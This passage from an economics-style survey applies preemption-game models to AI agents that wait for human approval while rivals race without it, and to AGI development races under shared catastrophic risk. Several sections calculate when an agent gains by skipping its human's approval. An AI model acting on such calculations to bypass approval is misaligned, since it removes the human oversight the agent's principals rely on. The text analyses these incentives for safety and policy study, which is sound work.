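When the follower's payoff falls over time, an agent that defers can do worse if its rival knows it will defer. Suppose the less attractive alternative in the ten-hour example loses 0.1 in value every hour, perhaps because other buyers are taking it. Two racing agents would act at hour 3.75, when leading and following are both worth 0.625. If one agent defers without its rival knowing, it still gets 0.625. If the rival knows, it waits until hour 10, when the alternative is worth nothing, and the deferring agent gets nothing.

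The follower's response may also need approval. When Ash adopts in year 3, Birch has until year 6 to get its purchase approved, so even a slow approval process does no harm. But if a buying agent must take the alternative immediately, and asking its human reduces the alternative's value by 0.5, the agent gets 0.5 instead of the 1 it would get by racing.

### When the deferential agent is the stronger one

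Two equally strong agents compete until neither gains from leading. If one is stronger, it keeps part of the gain from leading, but loses that part if it defers.

Suppose one of the agents in the ten-hour example gets 2 more than before whenever it leads, perhaps because it negotiates better prices. The weaker agent still prefers following until hour 4.3, so the stronger agent can safely wait until then. The stronger agent acts at that hour, just before the weaker one would, and gets 3. If it defers instead, it gets 1, so it loses 2, which is exactly its advantage. The weaker agent gets 1 whether it races or defers.

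*Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2012) attributes the general result to the economist Michael Riordan. In a two-player race, the more efficient firm goes first. Riordan called that firm a "weak leader" if the threat from its rival forces it to act before its own best date, as in this example, and a "strong leader" if the rival is weak enough to ignore.

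Pawlina and Kort (2004), in *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly*, found that weakness can even be an advantage. When two competing firms can make the same investment at different costs, the high-cost firm can gain from a rise in its own cost, because it becomes less of a threat and its rival waits longer. In the press example, suppose Birch always pays more for a press than Ash would in the same year.

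| Birch pays | First adoption | Ash gets | Birch gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as Ash | Year 3 | 105 | 105 |
| 10% more | Year 3.65 | 107.7 | 105.3 |
| One third more | Year 5 | 110.5 | 106 |
| Twice as much | Year 5 | 112 | 105 |

Birch earns the most when it pays a third more than Ash to adopt. Up to that point, each increase in Birch's cost delays the race and raises Birch's profit. Beyond that point, Ash already adopts at its own best date, so a higher cost only reduces Birch's profit. Even when Birch pays twice as much as Ash, it earns as much as it would if their costs were equal.

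If Ash knows that Birch will defer, this affects Ash's timing in the same way as Birch being weaker would. But Birch doesn't have to pay more for the press, so it gets 107 by deferring and at most 106 by being weaker.

However, a higher cost doesn't always help. Pawlina and Kort also describe cases in which equal firms would both wait and invest at the same late date. A slightly larger difference in costs can make the stronger firm want to invest first, which starts a race and leaves both firms worse off.

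### More than one rival

If several rivals skip approval, one agent may not slow them by deferring. Suppose a third agent joins the ten-hour example and any agent that does not lead gets 1. When one agent defers, the other two still race each other, and one of them acts at hour 4.3. The agent that defers gets 1, the same as it would get by racing.

Deference can even bring the first action forward. In the earlier market with three entrants, a lone firm earned 8 a year, and the firms entered in years 3, 5 and 7 and got 5 each. Now suppose that everyone knows one firm will wait until both others have entered:

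- The deferential firm enters in year 7 and gets 5, as before.
- The second firm no longer has to race for second place. It enters in year 6, its best date, and gets 6.
- The first firm now has the market to itself until year 6 instead of year 5. Being first is therefore more attractive, and the race for it doesn't stop until year 2, when entering first is also worth 6.

The deferential firm loses nothing, but the other two compete harder for first place because there is less competition for second. If the firm refused only to go first, nothing would change, because it would still race for second place in year 5.

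Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler used this mechanism to show that, with three firms, the strongest may choose not to enter first. If it did, its two weaker rivals would race for second place and soon end its monopoly. If a weaker firm enters first, the strong firm can wait longer before entering second, because the remaining rival is only a mild threat, and so the first firm's monopoly lasts longer. In one numerical example, a weaker firm enters first even though the two weaker firms' production costs are only 4% higher than the strong firm's. The strong firm still earns the most, so such a firm loses nothing by letting another go first.

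### Does the rival believe it?

A rival waits until hour 10 only if it is sure that the agent will not act sooner. Announcing that it will wait isn't enough for the agent to convince the rival, because if the rival believed the announcement and waited, the agent could act at hour 9.9 and get 4.93 instead of 1. A rival that foresees this will ignore the announcement unless something prevents the agent from acting early.

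The rival doesn't have to be right that the agent will defer, though. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that a player may delay only because it believes it won't be overtaken, and that it may believe this because it thinks its opponent feels safe too. An agent that is willing to race but has a reputation for deferring can therefore wait much longer than one whose rival expects a race.

In practice, a rival will often be unsure whether the agent it faces needs approval. Even a small doubt about this changes the equilibrium.

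### A small chance that the rival never goes first

In *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, Hendricks (1992) extended Fudenberg and Tirole's model so that neither firm is sure whether its rival can adopt first. Each firm is either an innovator or an imitator. An imitator lacks the people and equipment to adopt first, but once its rival has adopted, it can follow just as well as an innovator. Each firm knows its own type and believes that the other is an imitator with probability q.

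An imitator behaves like an agent that never acts first, but it does so because it lacks the ability, not because it needs approval. Hendricks proved that any positive q delays adoption.

Without doubt, Ash adopts in year 3 only because Birch would otherwise adopt immediately afterwards. With doubt, that threat breaks down:

1. Suppose that Ash is certain to adopt in year 3 if it is an innovator.
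2. If year 3 passes and Ash has not adopted, Birch concludes that Ash is an imitator. Birch then has no reason to hurry and plans to wait until year 5.
3. Ash can foresee this. By holding back in year 3, it can make Birch believe that it is an imitator, and then adopt just before year 5.

Ash therefore will not adopt with certainty in year 3. The same argument rules out certain adoption at any other date until just before year 5.

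In Hendricks's equilibrium, neither firm adopts until some date τ after the preemption time. Innovators then adopt at random times, so the longer a firm goes without adopting, the more likely it seems to be an imitator. By the leader's best date, every innovator has adopted or seen its rival adopt, so if neither firm has adopted, both must be imitators.

Agents that are willing to race (innovators) act like deferential ones (imitators). Before τ, the two types behave identically. After τ, an innovator that keeps waiting makes its rival more confident that it is an imitator. This helps the innovator because a rival that thinks it faces an imitator is less likely to rush.

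### How long does the doubt delay action?

While the firms act at random moments, each must be indifferent between acting now and waiting, so the rival's hazard rate λ is again L′(t) / (L(t) − F(t)).

Only innovators adopt first, so every moment without an adoption makes it more likely that the rival is an imitator. By Bayes' rule, this probability grows at the proportional rate λ. It must rise from q at date τ to 1 at the leader's best date, so the integral of λ between those dates must equal ln(1/q).

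Any doubt matters because of Steg's result that the accumulated rate is infinite over an interval that starts at the preemption time. Since log(1/q) is finite for any positive q, the random phase must start later than the preemption time.

Hendricks worked out the delay for payoffs that rise in straight lines. Measure time from the preemption time, and let T be the leader's best date. If the leader payoff rises at rate a and the follower payoff at a lower rate b, nobody acts before

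τ = T × q^((a − b)/a).

With q = 0.01, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 and τ is 0.1T. If b is 0.9, the exponent is 0.1 and τ is 0.63T, so a 1% chance that the rival never goes first preserves almost two thirds of the wait.

| Chance that the rival is an imitator, q | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01T | 0.10T | 0.63T |
| 10% | 0.10T | 0.32T | 0.79T |
| 50% | 0.50T | 0.71T | 0.93T |

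The delay is longest when the follower payoff rises almost as fast as the leader payoff. In that case, leading is never much better than following, so a firm is willing to act now only if its rival is very likely to act soon. When innovators act at such a high rate, a firm that doesn't act quickly reveals itself as an imitator. The random phase can then be short, and it starts late.

The first action usually comes soon after τ. With q = 0.01, there is an even chance that one of two innovators has acted by 0.12T when b = 0.5, and by 0.65T when b = 0.9.

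In the ten-hour example, the follower payoff is constant, so b is zero and a small doubt causes little delay. The preemption time is 5.7 hours before hour 10, so a 1% doubt delays the earliest action by about 3 minutes. For the presses, whose payoffs don't all rise linearly, the same calculation gives a delay of about 13 days for a 1% doubt and nearly ten months for a 50% doubt.

As q approaches zero, the outcome approaches the one Fudenberg and Tirole predicted. But Hendricks argued that early adoption may be less common than their model implies, because firms often have doubts about each other, and cited laboratory experiments with a similar game in support.

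In his model, when two imitators meet, neither ever adopts. This would be a problem for real approval processes, because two agents that need approval avoid it only if one of their humans eventually answers.

### What deferring costs when some rivals also defer

Once some agents are deferential, racing is worth more than the follower payoff, because a racer may meet a rival that lets it lead at the best date. Ekström and Wang (2024), in *Dynkin ghost games with asymmetry and consolation*, solved a related game in which a player doesn't know whether it has an active rival at all. If both players have the same payoffs and the follower payoff neither rises nor falls on average, a player expects

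(1 − q) × (follower payoff) + q × (payoff without a rival),

where q is now the chance that no rival is active.

In the ten-hour example with a 1% chance of a deferential rival, a racer expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04. An agent that never acts first gets 1, assuming two such agents would both settle for the alternative, so it loses 0.04 by deferring. If half of all rivals were deferential, a racer would expect 3, and an agent would lose 2 by deferring.

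An agent loses least by deferring when almost none of its rivals defer. As more agents defer, one that acts without waiting is more likely to meet a deferring rival and collect the whole rent, so the incentive to skip approval grows.

A reputation for deferring can help both racers even if only one of them has it. Suppose Ben's agent thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's agent needs approval, while Anna's agent is 99% sure that Ben's agent will race. In Ekström and Wang's equilibrium, the smaller of the two probabilities of competition determines both agents' expected payoffs. Ben's agent expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 and is in no hurry. If Anna's agent is in fact willing to race, it can benefit from that patience and also expects 3. If each agent were 99% sure that the other would race, both would expect only 1.04.

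The benefit goes to agents that are believed to be deferential but are not. An agent that really needs approval still gets a payoff of 1, and it gains from the delay only if the follower payoff rises, as it does for Birch.

### Falling behind without earning less

So far, each agent has cared only about its own payoff. In the ten-hour example, an agent that openly defers still gets 1, but its rival gets 5 instead of 1. After ten opportunities, the agent has earned 10 and its rival 50. If both started with a budget of 10, the deferential agent has a quarter of the combined total, whereas it would have had half if it had raced.

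This matters if customers prefer the larger firm, or if the richer firm can buy out the other. Hendricks's equilibrium has a similar gap, with the first adopter earning more than the second.

Suppose an agent subtracts a fraction s of its rival's payoff from its own when it compares outcomes. In the ten-hour example, racing is then worth 1 − s and deferring openly is worth 1 − 5s. An agent that cares at all about its relative position therefore loses 4s by deferring openly. It still loses nothing if it hides its deference, because a rival that expects a race acts at hour 4.3 and both get 1.

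If Birch defers openly, it earns 2 more and Ash earns 4 more, so Birch is better off deferring as long as s is below 1/2. Above that, Birch would rather race, with each earning 105, than defer and earn 107 while Ash earns 109.

If the market removes whichever firm is behind, a firm that defers may disappear even though it never earned less than it would have by racing. Whether that happens depends on how the market selects firms, which the preemption models leave out.

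### The rival's action is still unapproved

An agent that defers protects its human from its own mistakes, but not from the rival's. In the ten-hour example, the rival's errors affected only the rival, but they could also harm others, for instance if a badly checked order disrupted a supplier that both sides use.

Suppose an unchecked action by the rival would do 2 units of harm to the agent's human, and this harm shrinks steadily to zero by hour 10 as the rival completes its checks. The follower's payoff then starts at −1 and rises by 0.2 an hour to 1. If both agents race, leading and following have equal payoffs at hour 2, and each agent expects −0.6. If the rival knows the agent will defer, it waits until hour 10 and the agent gets 1. Open deference now yields 1.6 more than racing, because it gives the rival time to make its action safer.

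That gain depends on the rival's checks catching the kind of mistake that harms others. If only a human would notice the mistake, the harm stays at 2 however long the rival waits. The follower payoff is then −1 throughout, and two racing agents would act after 1.4 hours and expect −1 each. A deferential agent also gets −1, so it still loses nothing by deferring rather than racing, but its human suffers the harm from an action that no human approved.

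## Does a danger shared by everyone slow the race?

In the last example, the rival's mistakes could harm the agent's human, but the agent's mistakes harmed only its own side. Some actions endanger both sides, whoever takes them. For instance, a dangerous virus that escaped from one of two competing laboratories could infect the staff of both. In some models, rivals become more careful as the shared danger grows, but in others the size of the danger makes no difference.

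Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e, called enmity, measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster.

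Suppose two teams compete and neither knows its own or the other's capability, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If a team reduces its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε, which is worth ε × s × e. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance when s = 1/(2e). With e = 1, the teams choose s = 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time. With e = 0.5, they choose s = 1, which means full precautions.

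A worse disaster lowers e. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, then e is 1 when a disaster is also worth 0, and 0.5 when a disaster is worth −100. The shared danger therefore makes these teams more careful, because each team's own precautions affect the chance of a disaster.

More information can make teams less careful. With e = 1, the chance of a disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if each team learns its own capability, because weak teams then take fewer precautions to compensate.

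### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion for a preemption game. Two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that humans do. Deployment costs the leader I and succeeds with probability π. If it succeeds, it creates a value V, of which the follower gets a share S. If it fails, each player loses D. The payoffs are

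L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when L equals F, the condition that determines when somebody acts in a preemption game. The players deploy once V reaches

I / ((1 − 2S)π),

which does not depend on D.

Suppose the follower's share is 0.2, the chance of success is 0.5, the investment is 30 and each player loses 100 in a disaster. The players deploy when V reaches 30/(0.6 × 0.5) = 100. The leader then expects 40 − 50 − 30 = −40 and the follower expects 10 − 50 = −40, so both would have been better off if neither had deployed.

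| Disaster costs each player | Somebody deploys at | The leader breaks even at | The two players together break even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 260 |
| 200 | 100 | 325 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,325 | 2,060 |

Tan calls the range between the second and third columns the "suicide region", which runs from 100 to 200 when D = 100. A worse disaster widens this range without delaying deployment.

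He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country loses nothing if it neither attacks nor is attacked, so the danger appears only in the attacker's payoff. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only above a value of 160, or above 260 if D were 200.

In Tan's model, safety research raises π over time. At π = 0.8, the suicide region shrinks to between 62.5 and about 78, but players also deploy at a lower value than before. Tan compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment, so he doesn't work out how long players would wait for π to rise.

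Tan also argues that a small disaster would slow the race only if it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. As a warning, it might raise everyone's estimate of D, but D has no effect on the threshold. As evidence, he notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. However, the race would also have accelerated if the developers had thought a disaster unlikely.

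### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a liability that only the leader pays, so it doesn't cancel out. If the follower gets no share of the prize, a liability of 2D makes the leader wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players together. In the example, this raises the threshold from 60 to 260.

In practice, the leader would deposit money before deploying and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. But Tan's formula charges the leader only if deployment fails. If the leader is certain to lose the deposit, a deposit of 100 has the same effect as a liability of 200 that it pays half the time. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold.

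The second remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a commitment by AI developers to share very large profits. The share that makes the players wait until deployment is worthwhile for both together is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

or 38% in the example. With an equal split, neither player would ever want to lead, because the leader alone pays for the investment.

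At the threshold of 260, prize-sharing lets both players break even. Under the liability, each still expects to lose 50, because the leader pays the regulator 100 on average. Both would therefore still prefer that nobody deployed.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studied profit-sharing in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where giving the losers a share makes losing less bad. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model and proposes a voluntary scheme that would use gains from the race to speed up safety research, which would lower the value at which the leader breaks even.

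### When the rival might hold back

D cancels only because Tan compares leading with following, which assumes somebody is about to deploy. If nobody deploys, each player gets 0, and D matters again.

Suppose V has reached 150 and nobody has deployed. Leading is now worth −20 and following −35. A player that is sure its rival will deploy does better by going first, but one that is sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too, because it then gets 0 instead of −20.

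If the rival will otherwise deploy with probability y, holding back is worth −35y. Deploying first is better only if y is above 20/35, or 57%. This threshold rises to 82% if D is 200 and 97% if D is 1,000. A large shared danger therefore deters a player that has some doubt about whether its rival will act.

### A careful agent and a careless rival

D also cancels only if both players are equally likely to cause a disaster. Suppose a careful agent succeeds with probability 0.7 and its rival with probability 0.5. With D at 100, the agent's expected loss from a disaster is 30 if it goes first and 50 if the rival does, so going first reduces the loss by 20. In general, the reduction is D times the difference between the two probabilities, so a larger D gives the careful agent a stronger incentive to go first.

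The same difference gives the careless rival a reason to follow. The table shows the value of V above which each prefers leading to following, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Disaster costs each player | Careful agent prefers to lead above | Careless rival prefers to lead above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 115 |
| 50 | 43 | 154 |
| 100 | 22 | 192 |
| 150 | 0 | 231 |

If both players agree on who is more careful, the shared danger slows the race. With D = 100, the rival would rather follow until V reaches 192, so the more careful agent can wait until just before then, when leading is worth about 48 to it. If D were 0, the more careful agent would have to act before V reached 115.

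If each player believes it is the careful one, the danger speeds up the race. With D = 100, both want to lead once V reaches 22, although each expects to lose about 48 by leading. Tan calls the extra reason to go first the "saviour premium". In that case, a warning that raised everyone's estimate of D would bring deployment forward.

The careful agent has this advantage only if it completes its checks. Suppose it skips them to get ahead. If its chance of success is then 0.5, the same as its rival's, the expected loss from a disaster is 50 whoever goes first, so D cancels again. If its chance is only 0.4, going first adds 10 to the expected loss, and leading is better than following only if the value is above 182.

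A deferential agent that fears a careless rival therefore has a reason to go first once a human has approved its action, but not a reason to skip the approval. Skipping approval may win the agent the prize, but it doesn't make anyone safer.

### How far do two firms push a dangerous technology?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that a greater danger shortens the race. In their model, both firms develop a technology from the start and each decides when to stop for good, so "stopping" means restraint. While either firm continues, a disaster can happen at a hazard rate that may rise with the level of the more advanced technology. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

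A firm with a more advanced technology earns more, and its rival earns less. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the more advanced technology falls between two limits.

The upper limit is the level at which a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and expected the rival to go no further. There, the hazard rate has caught up with the rate at which further development raises the firm's profits. The firms don't go beyond this level, for the following reasons:

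1. If one firm has stopped at the upper limit, the other does best to stop too, because further development would add more danger than profit.
2. A firm that considers stopping there knows that its rival will see this and stop as well.
3. Stopping therefore ends the danger without letting the rival get ahead, which is better than continuing.

The lower limit is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had developed nothing. By assumption, a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to develop, so the last firm to stop reaches at least this level.

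In one of their examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize. The table uses their parameters, which make the hazard rate grow by about half with each unit of technology.

| Initial hazard rate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A higher hazard rate lowers both limits because it overtakes the growth of profits sooner. At a hazard rate of 0.8, the firms stop immediately.

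Competition still makes the race longer. If each firm got half of its prize regardless of who was ahead, both limits would be 1.0 at an initial hazard rate of 0.2. When the shares depend on who is ahead, the upper limit is 3.5.

### When it takes time to notice that a rival has stopped

These limits depend on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm learns this after a random delay. In their main example, with time in years, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 50% a year through its own development and shrink at 25% a year through its rival's. The hazard rate is 1, so a disaster happens after a year on average if either firm keeps developing. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year.

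If both firms stop at once, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profits. If both race forever, each gets 1.18 years' worth. If one stops and the other never does, the one that stops gets 0.74 years' worth. If detection were immediate, both would stop at the start.

When detection is slow, racing forever can be an equilibrium, though stopping together remains one too. The critical detection rate is 1/15 per year, or an average delay of 15 years. If detection is slower than this, a firm that expects its rival to race until it sees a stop does better by racing too.

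This requirement is not very strict. When detection takes 15 years on average, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing the stop before a disaster. A small chance is enough because stopping is worth so much if the rival follows.

If detection is faster, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each prefers to stop second. The second firm keeps developing until it learns that the first has stopped, so it ends up slightly ahead. The game becomes a war of attrition in which both firms may exceed the upper limit. Faster detection reduces the advantage of stopping second, so the firms exceed the limit by less.

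### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival will stop if stopping is the better choice. Fudenberg and Koh next consider a rival that may be a type that never stops. This type resembles a rival that skips approval, since nothing the other firm does will make it wait.

The firms can show restraint in two ways. One can stop first and hope that its rival notices and follows, or both can plan to stop at the same time. Suppose detection takes 2 years on average:

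- Stopping first is worth 3.24 if the rival is willing to stop and 0.74 if it isn't, compared with 1.18 for racing. It therefore pays if the rival is willing to stop with a probability of more than 17%.
- If both plan to stop together, a firm may be tempted to keep developing until it has confirmed that its rival really stopped. This is worth 5.45 instead of 10 if the rival did stop, and 1.18 instead of 0.74 if it never will. The firm should keep to the plan if the rival is willing to stop with a probability of at least 9%.

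This gives three zones of trust:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until a disaster happens |
| 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above 17% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and the chance that two willing firms race forever is limited |

In the highest zone, the upper limit on the chance that two firms willing to stop will race forever falls quickly as trust increases. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that its rival is willing to stop, the limit is 4.4%.

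These levels of trust are far below the 78% that an agent needed in the approval race, because disaster is so likely here and stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. But even with immediate detection, the probability that the rival is willing to stop must be at least 4.7%. Below that, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.

Faster detection can also destroy cooperation. Suppose the odds are 0.09 to 1, a probability of about 8%:

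- If detection takes three years on average, stopping together is an equilibrium, because a firm that waited for confirmation would probably suffer a disaster first.
- If it takes between about 2.3 years and 7 months (a detection rate between 0.43 and 1.79 per year), neither kind of restraint works. Confirmation comes fast enough to tempt a firm to wait for it, but too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile.
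- If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile, because a willing rival will probably follow before a disaster happens.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse if the firms trust each other very little.

### Why the models disagree

Tan finds that the size of the danger has no effect on the race, while Fudenberg and Koh find that a greater danger shortens it. A simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) shows why these findings differ.

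Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by taking fewer precautions. The first to develop it gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below 1/2. If at least one accelerates, both lose c.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

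| | Rival accelerates | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, c = 10 | 50 | 66 |
| Hold back, c = 10 | 34 | 60 |
| Accelerate, c = 30 | 30 | 46 |
| Hold back, c = 30 | 14 | 60 |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by 16, whatever the value of c, because the shared loss happens either way and cancels out, as in Tan's model. If the rival holds back, accelerating is better by 16 − c, because the country can still prevent the loss by holding back too.

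Which game the countries are in therefore depends on whether c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 here. If c is smaller, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each accelerates whatever the other does. If c is larger, they face a coordination problem, in which it is an equilibrium for both to hold back and also for both to accelerate. As in the cyber crisis, they then accelerate only if they doubt each other.

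Tan replies that this model describes countries before a race begins, while his own describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That default is an assumption about the rival and doesn't follow from the danger being shared. If both sides can still stop, the danger can deter them even after the race has begun.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the same result as Tan's if the rival never stops. Racing is then worth 1.18 and stopping 0.74. At a hazard rate of 10 instead of 1, both would be worth about 0.1, but racing would still be slightly better. The danger shortens the race in their model only because a firm that stops can expect its rival to stop too.

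Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round. Suppose c is 10 and that, in each round before AGI arrives, a country earns 1 more if both hold back than if it accelerates alone. The two countries can then hold back in equilibrium as long as the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below 1 in 7. Above that chance, the prize for being first outweighs the smaller gains from holding back in each round.

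In their model, c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second accelerating country made a disaster more likely, the danger would no longer cancel out completely, even against a rival certain to accelerate. With c = 10, for instance, holding back would be the better reply if both accelerating added a loss of more than 16.

### When the danger continues after firms stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends once both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that the result can reverse if the danger continues after they stop. A firm then compares the growth of its profits with a ratio, which is the rate at which further development raises the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard rate.

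Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and each further unit of technology adds 0.05 to the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is 0.1, a firm stops once its profits grow by less than 0.05/(0.1 + 0.1), or 25%, per unit. If the hazard rate is already 0.4, the firm continues until its profits grow by less than 10% per unit. It has less to lose from more development because a disaster will probably end its profits soon anyway.

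Firms can still hold back when a danger is lasting, if safety research can catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and resume whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Firms can avoid all danger by developing at the same pace as safety research, which is called pacing.

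In a made-up case, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. At top speed, a firm's own development raises its profits by 20% a year, and its rival's development lowers them by 10% a year. The discount rate is 30%, and the hazard rate is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. Profits grow at 10% a year if both firms race and at 5% if both keep pace with safety research.

- If the hazard rate is below 5% a year, the faster growth from racing is worth more than safety, and lasting restraint breaks down.
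- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects the other to do so.
- Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not. A firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival never does, because the danger it avoids outweighs the 10% growth in profits that it gives up.

In this model, a greater danger therefore favours restraint, and so does faster safety research. If that research advanced at 90% of the firms' top speed, the two boundaries would fall to 1% and 2%, because firms would gain little by moving faster than it.

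Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain at intermediate hazard rates. Suppose firms can hide their progress for some time before deploying a new technology, and each responds by racing when it finds that a rival has stopped pacing. A firm that secretly speeds up has a lead by the time its rival finds out. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, even a short period of secrecy rules out pacing as an equilibrium. At 9%, pacing remains an equilibrium only if progress stays hidden for no more than about six years. At 10% or more, firms can keep pacing however long progress stays hidden.

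## What lets waiting for approval survive competition?

Firms can keep pace with safety research because they fear a common danger. Rivals can also wait without one if the payoffs favor waiting or somebody changes the rules.

### Acting together, late

Ash and Birch raced because having the only new press was so profitable. Suppose a lone owner earns 14.5 a year instead of 16, and nothing else changes. A leader now does best by adopting in year 5.75, for a payoff of 108.06. If both firms wait and adopt together in year 6.5, each gets 108.25. Neither gains by moving early, because its rival would adopt in year 6, ending the lead after three months.

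Fudenberg and Tirole showed that late joint adoption is an equilibrium whenever the gain from preemption is small enough. The firms can settle on any date from the first one at which adopting together is worth as much to each firm as the best earlier lead (here, year 6.07) to the best date for adopting together (here, year 6.5).

The race is still an equilibrium. Leading is as good as following from year 4.5, and if each firm expects the other to adopt at that point, one of them does and both get 106.5. As in the cyber crisis, the firms wait only if they trust each other to wait.

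They also have to respond quickly. If Ash needs a month to react, Birch can gain 0.12 by adopting one month before the agreed date. If Ash needs nine months, Birch gains 0.56. In Steg's version with a list of dates, every response is delayed, so late joint adoption survives between firms that behave alike only if they ignore very small gains. A deferential agent can avoid the delay by having its human approve beforehand what it will do if the rival moves.

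### When coming second pays more

Some races never start because the follower does better than the leader. In *Better Late Than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) studied two firms that can each bring a product to market once. Each firm's product improves for as long as the firm keeps developing it. The first firm to enter has the market to itself for a while, and the second enters later with a better product.

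The outcome depends on when leading becomes as good as following. If this happens before the leader's best date, the firms race as usual. If it happens after that date, one firm enters at its best date because its rival would still rather follow. No rent is lost in this second case, which Dutta and colleagues call a maturation equilibrium, and the follower earns more than the leader.

In their main example, maturation requires customers who differ widely in how much they care about quality. By their formulas, the keenest customer has to value quality about 30 times as much as the least keen. If customers are alike, the two products compete mainly on price and the better one earns too little.

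Both firms would now prefer to be second. Dutta and colleagues argue that the established firm may be the one to go first. A new product would take sales from its old one, so its best date for leading is later than a newcomer's. The newcomer can let its own best date pass, which makes it believable that it will not lead, and the established firm then has to.

A follower can also learn from the leader's result. Suppose two agents are considering the same action, which is worth +10 to both with probability 0.7 and −10 to both otherwise. If one acts, the other sees the result and, if it is good, can still collect a share s of the value. Acting first without approval has an expected value of 4 and following has an expected value of 7s, so following is better if s is above 57%. The rival's attempt then reveals whether the action is good, as a human's answer would. If the chance of success is 90%,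 s has to be above 89%, so confident agents are again the hardest to get to wait.

### When the value of acting fluctuates

An investor who can wait has an option, the right but not the obligation to invest later. The option is worth more when future profits are less certain, because the investor can take the good outcomes and skip the bad ones. Waiting for approval is valuable for the same reason.

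Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found that competition can strengthen the option to wait, though it might be expected to destroy it. In the model, two firms can each pay to start research towards the same patent, whose value fluctuates. Once a firm starts, it makes the discovery at a constant hazard rate, and the first to discover takes the whole prize. A firm that starts first may win before its rival begins, but its start also makes waiting riskier for the rival, which therefore joins sooner. If the rival would join soon enough, both firms hold back for fear of setting off a patent race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away near the finish.

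Competing firms are more likely to both delay when the patent's value is more volatile, when discoveries come more slowly, or when firms discount the future more heavily. This delay can last too long. Two cooperating firms would start one project earlier and add the other later, whereas the competitors start both at once after a long pause.

Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, derived an exact condition for joint waiting in a more general model. In one of their examples, a lone investor's profit falls by 25% when a follower arrives. The follower earns 40% less than a lone investor would, and two firms that invest together each earn 20% less than a lone investor would. The discount rate is 5% and profits have no upward trend. The table uses their formulas to show the profit level at which a firm first invests in this example, as a multiple of a lone investor's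 break-even level.

| Annual volatility of profits | In a race | Lone investor | Both wait and invest together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.86 | Not an equilibrium |
| 40% | 1.66 | 3.30 | 4.12 |
| 60% | 2.15 | 5.42 | 6.77 |

Joint waiting becomes possible when profit volatility reaches about 34%. Above that, firms that trust each other wait longer than a firm with no rival. Firms that race respond much less to uncertainty. In this example, the first to act never waits beyond a multiple of 6.7, however volatile profits become.

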